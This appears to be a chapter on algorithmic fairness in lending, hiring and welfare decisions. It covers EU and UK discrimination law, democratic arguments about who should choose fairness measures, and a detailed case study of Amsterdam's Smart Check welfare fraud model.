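EU law makes a distinction similar to the American one. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify the rule objectively. Neither requires intent. EU directives cover race in employment, education, welfare and services such as housing, but cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment, though national laws often go further.

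Organisations can seldom justify direct discrimination, even with accurate statistics. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because their risks differed. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this, with effect from December 2012. An insurer therefore cannot use sex in its pricing model to calibrate scores for women and men, although it can use other facts that predict the same risks.

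To justify indirect discrimination, an organisation must have a legitimate aim and pursue it by appropriate and necessary means. To prevent tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but below two metres elsewhere. In *CHEZ* (2015) the Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to consider whether other measures would work equally well, and whether the policy did disproportionate harm by stigmatising residents and making it hard for them to read their meters. A welfare office that used people's neighbourhoods to predict fraud would face similar questions.

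This test is much stricter than the one the Office of Legal Counsel proposes, because an employer would have to show that it needed the model, not just that the model was helpful. But European courts don't apply a fixed ratio such as four-fifths, so developers have less guidance about how large a disparity must be before it needs a justification. Britain has kept the same two concepts since leaving the EU. Its Equality Act counts nationality as part of race, so the DWP might have to justify a model that refers non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, even if the model doesn't use nationality as an input.

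EU law also limits corrections that treat groups differently. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule from another German state because officials there could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. A model that automatically gave women a lower threshold would look more like the Bremen rule.

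### Data for testing and the delayed AI Act

Checking a model for indirect discrimination requires knowing who belongs to which group, and European privacy law can prevent developers from using this information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so developers can test for disparities between men and women more easily than between ethnic groups.

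Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a further exception that lets suppliers of high-risk systems process these sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Suppliers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with others, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The exception allows a supplier to use data about ethnicity to test its model, but does not make it lawful to use ethnicity when deciding who gets a job.

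The EU's AI Act treats several uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment tools, credit scores and systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. Suppliers of these systems must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act does not specify which fairness measure they should use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU directives on discrimination still apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant may have trouble proving a case without the records that the Act would have required.

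The United States is developing a similar gap in evidence in a different way. According to Greene, the EEOC argues that its annual workforce reports are unnecessary for enforcement, burden employers and may encourage discrimination. After the St George's inquiry, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality took the opposite view and asked for more data on applicants' racial origin. Ending the EEOC reports may remove an incentive for employers to aim for quotas, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

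### What the law settles, and for how long

Under US law, an employer whose model selects 60% of men and 42% of women may not use separate cut-offs for the two sexes. The law leaves the employer to decide what the model should predict, which fairness measures to report and how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. Whether the employer must justify the gap depends on who challenges it. In 2024 the EEOC could have demanded a validation study. By 2026 the EEOC was no longer bringing such cases, but a rejected applicant could still sue, and so could California's civil rights agency if the job was there.

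Some of these rules are easier to change than others. A new president can revive enforcement with an order, much as President Trump ended it, while replacing the guidelines takes a formal process. Only Congress can amend Title VII, as it did in 1991, partly to override the Supreme Court's ruling in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), which had made it harder for workers to challenge an employer's justification. But if the Court adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument, Congress could not restore the broader liability with an ordinary statute.

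## Who should choose, and why the choice is political

The law rules out some corrections, and an organisation has to choose among the rest. Suppose the invented lender considers approving 60 more applicants from group B, each with a 70% chance of repaying, while still refusing group A applicants with the same score. Assume that local law allows this. Of the 60, 42 would repay and 18 would default.

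| | Present rule | With 60 more approvals in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (A, B) | 60%, 30% | 60%, 36% |
| True positive rate (A, B) | 80%, 80% | 80%, 94% |
| False positive rate (A, B) | 30%, 8.6% | 30%, 11.1% |
| Precision (A, B) | 80%, 80% | 80%, 78% |
| Profit | £18,000 | £16,800 |

The change narrows the gaps between groups in selection rates and false positive rates, but it makes their true positive rates and precision unequal and costs £1,200. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Wong argues that such a choice is primarily political and only secondarily technical.

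### The argument in five steps

1. The measures conflict, so the lender cannot satisfy all of them.
2. Facts alone do not rank the measures.
3. Reasonable people rank them differently.
4. Whatever the lender chooses will bind and burden people who disagree with it.
5. Technical skill therefore does not give anyone the authority to choose.

The impossibility theorems already establish the conflict, and more facts would not end it. Both columns of the table are accurate, and more precise figures would not settle whether narrowing the gap in selection rates by six points is worth opening a 14-point gap in true positive rates. Wong points out that people disagree here about values rather than about how to achieve them. Designing a better algorithm cannot resolve the dispute, because people disagree about what makes an algorithm better.

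People with different stakes in a decision also care about different error rates. Wong takes an example from a 2018 talk by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. A judge who uses COMPAS wants to know what share of the defendants it flags will reoffend (its precision). A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged by mistake. Neither concern is unreasonable. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people can share the general idea but disagree about what it requires.

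The lender also cannot avoid the dispute by staying neutral. In *A More Equal Future?*, Simons and Frankel (2022) imagine a social network that learns that women click more often on advertisements for lower-paid jobs. The company will show women lower-paid jobs unless it intervenes, and intervening means deciding that this difference between men and women should not count. They argue that in a democracy, citizens have to keep debating which differences matter.

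The fourth step concerns applicants, who cannot opt out of the lender's measure. Many moral philosophers hold that it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose a serious risk on people without their consent. Wong also appeals to the "all-affected principle" in democratic theory, which gives people a say, directly or through representatives, in decisions that significantly affect them.

The last step follows more easily if fairness in algorithms means the same thing as fairness elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* concludes that the term has no special moral meaning. A data scientist knows better than anyone what each column of the table would do, but has no special training in judging which one is fair.

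### Objections to each step

Some philosophers think that one measure is correct and the others do not compete with it, but the measure they defend, calibration, does not settle the lender's case. Hedden's argument rules out every measure except calibration, and *Fairness*, a philosophical chapter on the same dispute, defends calibration as a measure of fairness while treating some other aims as questions of justice. Both columns use the same scores, so if the scores are calibrated under the present rule, they are calibrated under the alternative too. The lender would still have to decide how to use them, and calling that decision a question of justice does not make it technical.

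Being right also does not give someone the authority to decide for others. A doctor who knows which operation would be best for a patient still needs the patient's consent. If calibration is all there is to fairness, a legislature has a good reason to require it, but a developer is not entitled to impose it on people who have not been persuaded.

Rodolfa and colleagues removed large disparities with almost no loss of precision. This supports another objection, that the conflict hardly matters in practice, and it weakens the case for an elaborate procedure. If two models predict equally well, few people will object to using the one with the smaller disparity. However, even a small average loss of precision can seriously harm the few people who lose a loan or a place on a programme as a result.

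Where the legislature has already decided, the developer should obey, because people with the authority to make the political choice have made it. But discrimination law leaves most of the choice between measures open, and some of that law has changed since 2025. Wong adds that legislation is slow to change and that it protects people who share listed traits, whereas a model can disadvantage people grouped by patterns that no statute mentions.

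Private firms often make value choices without asking anyone, and few people would call it illegitimate for a supermarket to stock cheap food instead of organic food. If one lender in ten uses an odd measure of fairness, a refused applicant can try the other nine, but if all ten buy their scores from the same company, that company's choice works much more like a law. The argument therefore applies to private firms by degree, depending on how much people need what the firm provides and how easily they can get it elsewhere. Most people can shop at another supermarket, but a jobseeker may find the same screening software at every large employer.

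A more serious objection is that if the choice belongs to the public, the larger group may choose whatever suits it. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, accept this danger and draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's distinction between domination and oppression. People are dominated when others set the conditions of their lives without giving them any say, and oppressed when institutions prevent them from developing their abilities or expressing their experience. Citizens whose elected government ordered a welfare model have had an indirect say, so the model does not dominate them, but it can still oppress a minority whose views nobody considered. Wielinga and Buijsman want such groups to have representatives whose views carry real weight. A political choice also need not be made by majority vote, and discrimination law exists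 partly to prevent majorities from making some choices.

Finally, some people think good results are enough to give authority. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Holm, who argued in 2023 that the legitimacy of an algorithm in referral decisions depends only on how accurate and fair it is. This is plausible when everyone agrees on what a good result would be, but it cannot settle the lender's case, where people disagree about that.

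Wielinga and Buijsman also cite research in which people accepted unfavourable outcomes more readily if they had been heard. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. They rated the algorithm as fairer than before, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. The participants may have valued being consulted or discovered that the division was already good. Either way, the experiment measured how fair people thought the process was, and an organisation can make people feel heard while ignoring them.

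### Wong's four conditions, applied to the lender

For making such choices, Wong borrows a procedure from healthcare. Even rich countries cannot pay for every treatment, and people disagree about which patients should come first. Norman Daniels and James Sabin concluded that no principle was precise enough to settle these disputes, so they asked when a patient refused treatment would still have reason to accept the decision. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions.

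The first is publicity, which means the lender would publish its choice of measure and its reasons. Wong adds that the lender should explain the consequences in everyday language and say which groups they affect. Wong considers using a model illegitimate if the firm cannot do this. The lender might write: "We approve some people in group B who have a 70% chance of repaying, but refuse people in group A with the same chance. About three in ten of the extra borrowers will default."

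Few explanations of algorithms contain this kind of information. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticises two popular approaches. The first is to tell a refused applicant what would have changed the result, such as another £2,000 in savings, but the applicant has to take this on trust and learns nothing about whether the rule is fair. The second is to disclose technical details, which mainly helps experts. Pamuk instead wants governments to justify the system as a whole by explaining who benefits, who bears the burden, and how this compares with standards set through politics.

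The second condition, relevance, requires the lender's reasons to be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. "It makes us more money" will not persuade a refused applicant, but "we cannot lend at all if we lose money" might. Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never properly defined "fair-minded". Wong therefore favours a replacement condition from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they consider how acceptable each option is to the people who like it least, and choose the option for which that acceptability is highest.

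This test would probably rule out levelling down, which hurts some applicants and helps nobody. It is less helpful with the 60 extra approvals. Under the present rule, the people with the strongest complaint may be the 42 reliable applicants in group B who are refused. Under the alternative, they may be applicants in group A who see others with the same score approved, or the 18 borrowers left with debts they cannot pay. Wong accepts that the test does not resolve competing claims. But it does direct attention to the people who lose most and stop the lender from overriding them by citing overall efficiency.

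The third condition is a way to challenge and revise decisions. A refused applicant should be able to correct a mistake in their record, but Wong's condition also covers the rule itself. If the extra borrowers defaulted much more often than predicted, or a new technique removed the conflict, the lender would have to reconsider. The chance to appeal also lets people who were left out of the original decision be heard.

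The fourth condition is regulation. Without it, a firm has little reason to meet the other three if its competitors do not. A public agency would check that the lender had published its reasons and heard appeals. Lenders in the United States are currently less likely to face this condition than the other three, because federal agencies have stopped pursuing unintended disparities.

Wong leaves large questions open, such as who should take part and how to include people who do not express themselves in formal arguments. The procedure would also be expensive for a small lender. Its main advantage is that someone who loses under it can find out why and try to change the rule.

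### Public reason

Binns had already linked accountability for algorithms to public reason, an idea developed by John Rawls. People in a free society hold different religious and moral beliefs, so those who exercise power over them should give reasons that do not depend on any one set of beliefs. For example, an official may close a road on Sundays because residents need a quiet day, but not because God commands rest.

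Binns argues that an organisation that uses a model must justify both its standards of evidence and its moral standards to the people it decides about. A lender, for example, would have to defend its view that a missed phone bill predicts default, and also its choice to hold a youthful mistake against someone for years. Showing that the model was accurate on the test data addresses only the standards of evidence.

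Public reason works well for excluding measures that an organisation chose because its managers dislike a group, or because the software happened to offer them. But it does not always leave a single answer, since "reliable borrowers should have an equal chance" and "approval should mean the same for everyone" are both reasons that people of any faith or party could accept. An organisation would therefore still need a procedure like Wong's to choose between them.

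### Fairness as a property of the whole system

Wong assumes that the choice between measures is worth arguing about. Narayanan (2026) is less sure. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision system, including the organisation, its staff, the people it decides about and the society around them. On this view, asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error.

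Kentucky provides evidence for this view. When the state introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, a disparity that nobody could have found by testing the scores. It arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more in response than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. White and Black defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release.

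A model can also pass every comparison between groups and still be useless. Software that scored people at random would, on average, satisfy demographic parity. Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One tool, Retorio, gave a job applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video.

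Narayanan's account of how organisations set goals bears most directly on who should choose. A model's goals must be stated in advance, and many technologists imagine that officials first rank their values and then look for the policy that best serves them. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot work this way. A person who prefers liberty to security in one case may prefer security in another, where keeping the same liberty would mean giving up much more security. Officials need to know how much of one value to give up for a little more of the other, and people find this out only by comparing actual policies.

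The lender's managers would learn little by agreeing that fairness matters more than profit. They can instead decide whether to give up £1,200 to approve 60 people with a 70% chance of repaying. If they say yes, they might well still refuse to give up £6,000 to approve another 60 with a 50% chance, 30 of whom would default. No general ranking of fairness and profit would predict both decisions.

Narayanan concludes that organisations may have to work out their goals while they build and test a model, so that people can see what each set of priorities would do. He describes a survey of one such trade-off, in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that a court should detain someone only if the risk of serious crime is extremely high, and that no existing tool can identify such people.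 Those who set detention thresholds rarely have this kind of evidence.

He also argues that these disputes belong in democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections. In 2016 an investigation found that White Americans were more than twice as likely as Black Americans to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost. Researchers could invent a measure to support almost any view of how far the company should correct for the country's history, but the public would resist one it found unacceptable.

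One reply is that a model's statistics are often the best available evidence about the system around it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared groups and discovered that a health model neglected Black patients, and the manufacturer then worked on a better label. Narayanan largely accepts this reply, so the title of his chapter is stronger than his position. In an earlier book, he and his co-authors described fairness measures as diagnostics that can warn of discrimination. He also credits campaigners with several successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women.

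Lindblom's argument is also a reason to use the measures. If people can discover their values only by comparing options, they need to know how the options differ, including in their error rates. Without the table, the lender's managers could not have considered the 60 approvals.

The harder reply is that a group the public has long treated badly might wait many years for public opinion to change, since redistribution is, as Narayanan notes, unpopular in the United States. Campaigners say that such groups have waited long enough. Narayanan calls this stance strategically unwise, whatever its moral merits. He may be right about tactics, but that does not answer the campaigners' complaint about justice.

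### How the choice reaches data scientists

In many organisations nobody with authority considers the question. Someone has already made the choice during problem formulation, the stage that includes choosing a label. A lender might want to support small businesses. Its data scientist finds that the records follow loans for only 12 months, so defines success as no missed payment in that time. This definition counts against farmers and hoteliers, whose income is seasonal, though nobody decided to disfavour them.

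Passi and Barocas studied this process in 2019 by spending six months with a company's data science team. They found that the team kept renegotiating what problem it was trying to solve, seldom with explicit ethical questions in mind. Narayanan cites their work for what he considers the worst outcome, in which technologists set an organisation's goals according to what is technically convenient. In public bodies, he objects to technologists setting goals at all, because they lack the proper authority. One of his examples is organ transplants, where allocation algorithms have put saving the most lives or years of life ahead of other moral considerations, with little public debate.

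Public servants can be in the same position. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a 2021 study which found that Dutch municipalities often developed algorithms at the discretion of civil servants rather than through a policy decision. At St George's, one member of staff made the choice by copying the panel.

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that was trying to make the choice deliberately. Kiva is an American non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers in 79 countries. Its algorithms do not judge creditworthiness, but they recommend loans to lenders and so affect who gets funded. The researchers held three workshops with nine employees from five departments between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees had to decide which loans to show a new lender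 and which to recommend by email to an existing one.

They disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One called it "playing God" to promote the loans that Kiva considers most deserving, and preferred to give lenders good filters. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Each group agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many visitors became lenders, and how often loans that were about to expire or nearly funded reached their target. But no group could combine its indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody knew how improving one would affect the others. One employee proposed giving each indicator a starting weight and adjusting the weights after seeing the results, which is close to what Lindblom thought officials already do.

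The engineers knew the system best but had the least contact with the people it affected. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore mixed them with staff who worked with lenders or local partners. No borrowers or lenders took part, partly because of privacy and language, so staff had to speak for them. That may have influenced the indicators. Employees argued that more lenders would mean more money for borrowers, but a borrower whose loan the site never shows might have chosen a different measure. Kiva's mission is financial equity, and a commercial lender would probably give its staff less time to discuss fairness.

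### What the public thinks is fair

An organisation could also ask the public. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, ran two online experiments with American residents. Participants read about two people who had each applied for $50,000 to start a business, when the loan officer had only $50,000 to lend. They rated three ways of dividing the money from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair). The officer could give it all to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split it equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional shares would be about $31,800 and $18,200.

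In the first experiment, 200 people each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. They rated the proportional division as fairer than the equal one for all four pairs. They also preferred it to giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50%, or 70% and 40%, but did not clearly prefer it when the gap was wider.

The second experiment, with 1,800 other people, added the applicants' race. Participants again judged proportional division fairest overall. When the rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, they thought giving the better applicant all the money was fairer than splitting it equally, but only if the better applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

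These results are of limited use to a real lender. A bank usually has to approve or refuse a loan rather than share it out, and most participants were white and had attended college. The proportional rule, called "calibrated fairness" in the study, also has little to do with calibration within groups.

Other studies have not identified one measure that people favour everywhere. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of them from the United States and almost all from Western democracies. Srivastava and colleagues found that demographic parity best matched most people's choices about predictions of crime and of skin cancer. Harrison and colleagues found that people preferred a criminal justice model with equal false positive rates across groups to one with equal accuracy. The two studies offered participants different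 options, so their results are compatible.

People's answers also depended on who they were and what they knew. In two studies, participants thought an algorithm was fairer when it gave them a good result. American conservatives were more willing than liberals to let a model use race or gender. Many people opposed using these traits in pretrial decisions until researchers told them that doing so could help minorities. In another study, people who understood the mathematical definition of a fairness measure were more likely to reject the measure. First reactions to a survey question are therefore a poor guide to what people would think after discussing it.

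Even a reliable survey would not give an organisation authority to choose. It records what people prefer, but gives those on the losing side no reason to accept the result. Wong makes this objection to a proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to let online participants vote on which facts a model may use. The participants would never have to hear from anyone their vote harmed. Surveys are better at testing claims of consensus, such as a developer's belief that everyone would accept a particular measure.

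### Involving the people affected

Participatory design goes further than a survey because it involves affected people in the design work. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, separates three things that companies call "democratising AI": letting more people use it, letting more people help build it, and giving people control over how it is governed. Only the last would let applicants influence the lender's choice between measures. Lin calls it "democracy washing" when the phrase is used loosely to deflect scrutiny.

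Participants may disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues consulted people involved in matching food donations with charities, and Starke and colleagues report that preferences for equality, need or efficiency varied within groups as well as between them. A representative of borrowers therefore speaks for people with differing views, and consulting them may not give an organisation a simple mandate.

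Taking part is also a burden. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection that the most marginalised people have the least time, money and influence to devote to it. Participants may also be exploited if they help a company introduce its product smoothly and gain little themselves. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, and finding other ways to learn the needs of people who are too ill or busy to attend. They think it is unfair to ask people to take part if their participation cannot have an effect.

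An organisation can check this in advance by deciding what it will do if the participants say no. If it would go ahead regardless, it is asking for advice and should say so. Amsterdam faced this question when it consulted its Participation Council, which includes people who receive benefits.

### What to decide, what to refer and what to record

A data scientist cannot refer every decision to someone else, and much of the work is properly technical. The table divides the work by stage.

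| Stage | Decide | Refer upward | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the data are accurate and complete enough | Which goal the label should represent | The labels considered and whom each would disadvantage |
| Fairness measure | How to calculate each one, and how uncertain it is | Which takes priority when they conflict | Every measure calculated, including those the model fails |
| Model | Which technique to use, and which models to discard because another is better in every relevant respect | How much accuracy or money to give up for a smaller disparity | The serious alternatives and their results |
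| Threshold | What each possible threshold would do | How to weigh one kind of error against the other | Who set it, when and why |
| Use | Whether the model performs as it did in testing | Whether to use a model at all, and how people can appeal | Complaints, the date of the next review and what would bring it forward |

If Lindblom was right, the data scientist should bring managers concrete options rather than abstract questions. A manager asked how much the lender values equality will probably say "a lot", but can give a useful answer about 60 more loans, 18 more defaults and £1,200. The options should include at least one that the data scientist would not choose, since whoever selects the options makes part of the decision.

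The question of which ideal of fairness to use should go to someone with the authority to decide it, and a line manager may have no more authority than the data scientist. In a public body, it should go to someone who answers to elected representatives, and in a company, to someone who can commit the firm to publishing its reasons and hearing appeals. Questions about using a protected trait should go to a lawyer first, because some of the options may be illegal.

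A data scientist who asks which fairness measure to use may get no reply, or be told to use whatever is standard. They may then have to choose a measure to finish the work. They should record that the choice is provisional, that no one with authority has approved it, and which groups would do better under another measure.

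## Amsterdam's welfare screening model, from design to cancellation

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a machine learning model, to screen welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019, tested it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Officials gave journalists the model's code and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing. As a result, outsiders know far more about Smart Check than about most government models. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are rare.

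### What the city wanted

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Until 2007, the department visited every applicant at home.

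Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes internal documents in which the city aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of those cases, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

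Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city was less interested in catching fraudsters than in keeping people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much must repay the excess. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. By this reasoning, a missed error can hurt the applicant as well as the city.

Officials also knew how badly other Dutch projects had gone. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a scorecard that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

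### The training data, the features and the threshold

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label based on what the investigators had concluded. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively, so the model could reproduce their biases. The records also covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate.

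The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how each feature affected a score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Employees reviewed each flagged application before it could be refused. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official public record in the Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

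### One model, several verdicts

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

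Lighthouse Reports gives more detailed figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last row of this table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |

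The false positive share is a fraction of the whole group, while the false positive rate is a fraction of only those who did not need investigating. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion of the group who did not need investigating. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is 60%.

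These base rates fit the past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy". They cannot describe ordinary applicants, because caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. The trial on later applications is another possible source, since Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset and the ratio between the two false positive shares (1.29) also matches the 30% gap in that trial. The past investigations still seem the likelier source, because a model that flagged between a third and a half of new applications could hardly have reduced the number of investigations. If so, the 60% applies only to non-Dutch people whom caseworkers already suspected, not to non-Dutch applicants in general.

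Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch people depends on the measure. It flagged them more often than Dutch people and wrongly flagged a larger share of them, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The rate of wrongful flags for non-Dutch people was 1.3 times the Dutch rate among all applicants, and 1.7 times the Dutch rate among applicants who did not need investigating.

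The figures also imply that the model flagged 59% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed investigating and 44% of the Dutch ones. A critic of welfare surveillance might see this as further evidence of bias against non-Dutch people, but for an official trying to keep people out of debt, it means the model protected Dutch applicants less well.

### Why the city chose false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, so all groups should bear this harm equally. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the predictions and too little to their effect on vulnerable groups.

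This is a defensible reason, but equal false positive shares do not give innocent people in each group the same protection. Suppose a model flagged 40% of each group in the table and was wrong about 35% of those it flagged. The false positive share would be 14% in both groups. Because a smaller share of the non-Dutch people had nothing for an investigation to find, the false positive rate would still be 35% for them and 26% for Dutch people.

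The difference matters much less among ordinary applicants, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If 6% of one group and 8% of another needed investigating, a false positive share of 10% in both would give false positive rates of 10.6% and 10.9%. The city's choice of measure therefore affected its conclusions from the training data far more than it would have affected conclusions from new applications.

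More seriously, the measure does not count errors the model misses, even though the city wanted to prevent debts. A model that flagged nobody would have satisfied the measure perfectly. The city relied on its other aims to rule out such a model.

### What reweighting changed

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among people investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among people who had not needed investigating. Nationality was still not one of the model's 15 features, but the city had to use it to reweight the data.

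The correction made the false positive shares in the earlier applications almost equal between people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and between Dutch and non-Dutch people. In the city's tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. The city did not try to correct the disparity between men and women, which remained.

The correction substantially widened another gap, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The first model's figures show how this can happen. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share from 17.68% to 13.70% by flagging 45% of non-Dutch applicants instead of 53%. About 30% of the remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, and the gap would have grown from six percentage points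 to nine.

The first model also had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children. Reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not checked for.

The impossibility theorems do not rule out reducing bias by several definitions at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates them when it describes these trade-offs as a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If the city had investigated a random half of the people the first model flagged, it would have halved the gaps in investigation rates, false positive shares and false positive rates, measured in percentage points. The share of investigations that were mistaken would have stayed the same in each group. This would have been a poor policy, because the city would have found only half as many errors.

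As with the invented lender, halving both kinds of error in each group would have narrowed all these gaps without that loss. The city's reweighting involved a trade-off, but that particular trade-off was not mathematically necessary.

### The people who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project when the city consulted them. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. Officials first presented the plan to the council in late 2021.

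After three meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment, which it called a threat to citizens' fundamental rights. It objected to the lack of democratic control and thought that analysing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Meeting a fairness measure could not have resolved the objection about proportionality, because a model that treats every group equally can still intrude on too many people.

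The council's advice changed the model but did not stop the city from building it. The city cut the number of variables it was considering and dropped age, which the council considered discriminatory. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, participation played a "crucial role" in development. That is true of the choice of variables, but the city treated the council's answer on whether to build the model at all as advice it could decline. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea.

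Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the project's premise. He warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by data about past behaviour.

City council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She later said that the city had many protocols but had never settled its policy on profiling or what it meant by bias. By the time the council could discuss those questions, officials had already chosen a fairness measure and the groups to apply it to.

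### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Sources disagree about when it took place. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the city had built it to flag fewer. According to the journalists, it was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The disparities between groups had reversed since the first trial.

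| | Dutch or non-Dutch people wrongly flagged more often | Women or men wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The sources also differ on whether the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer make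 the comparison.

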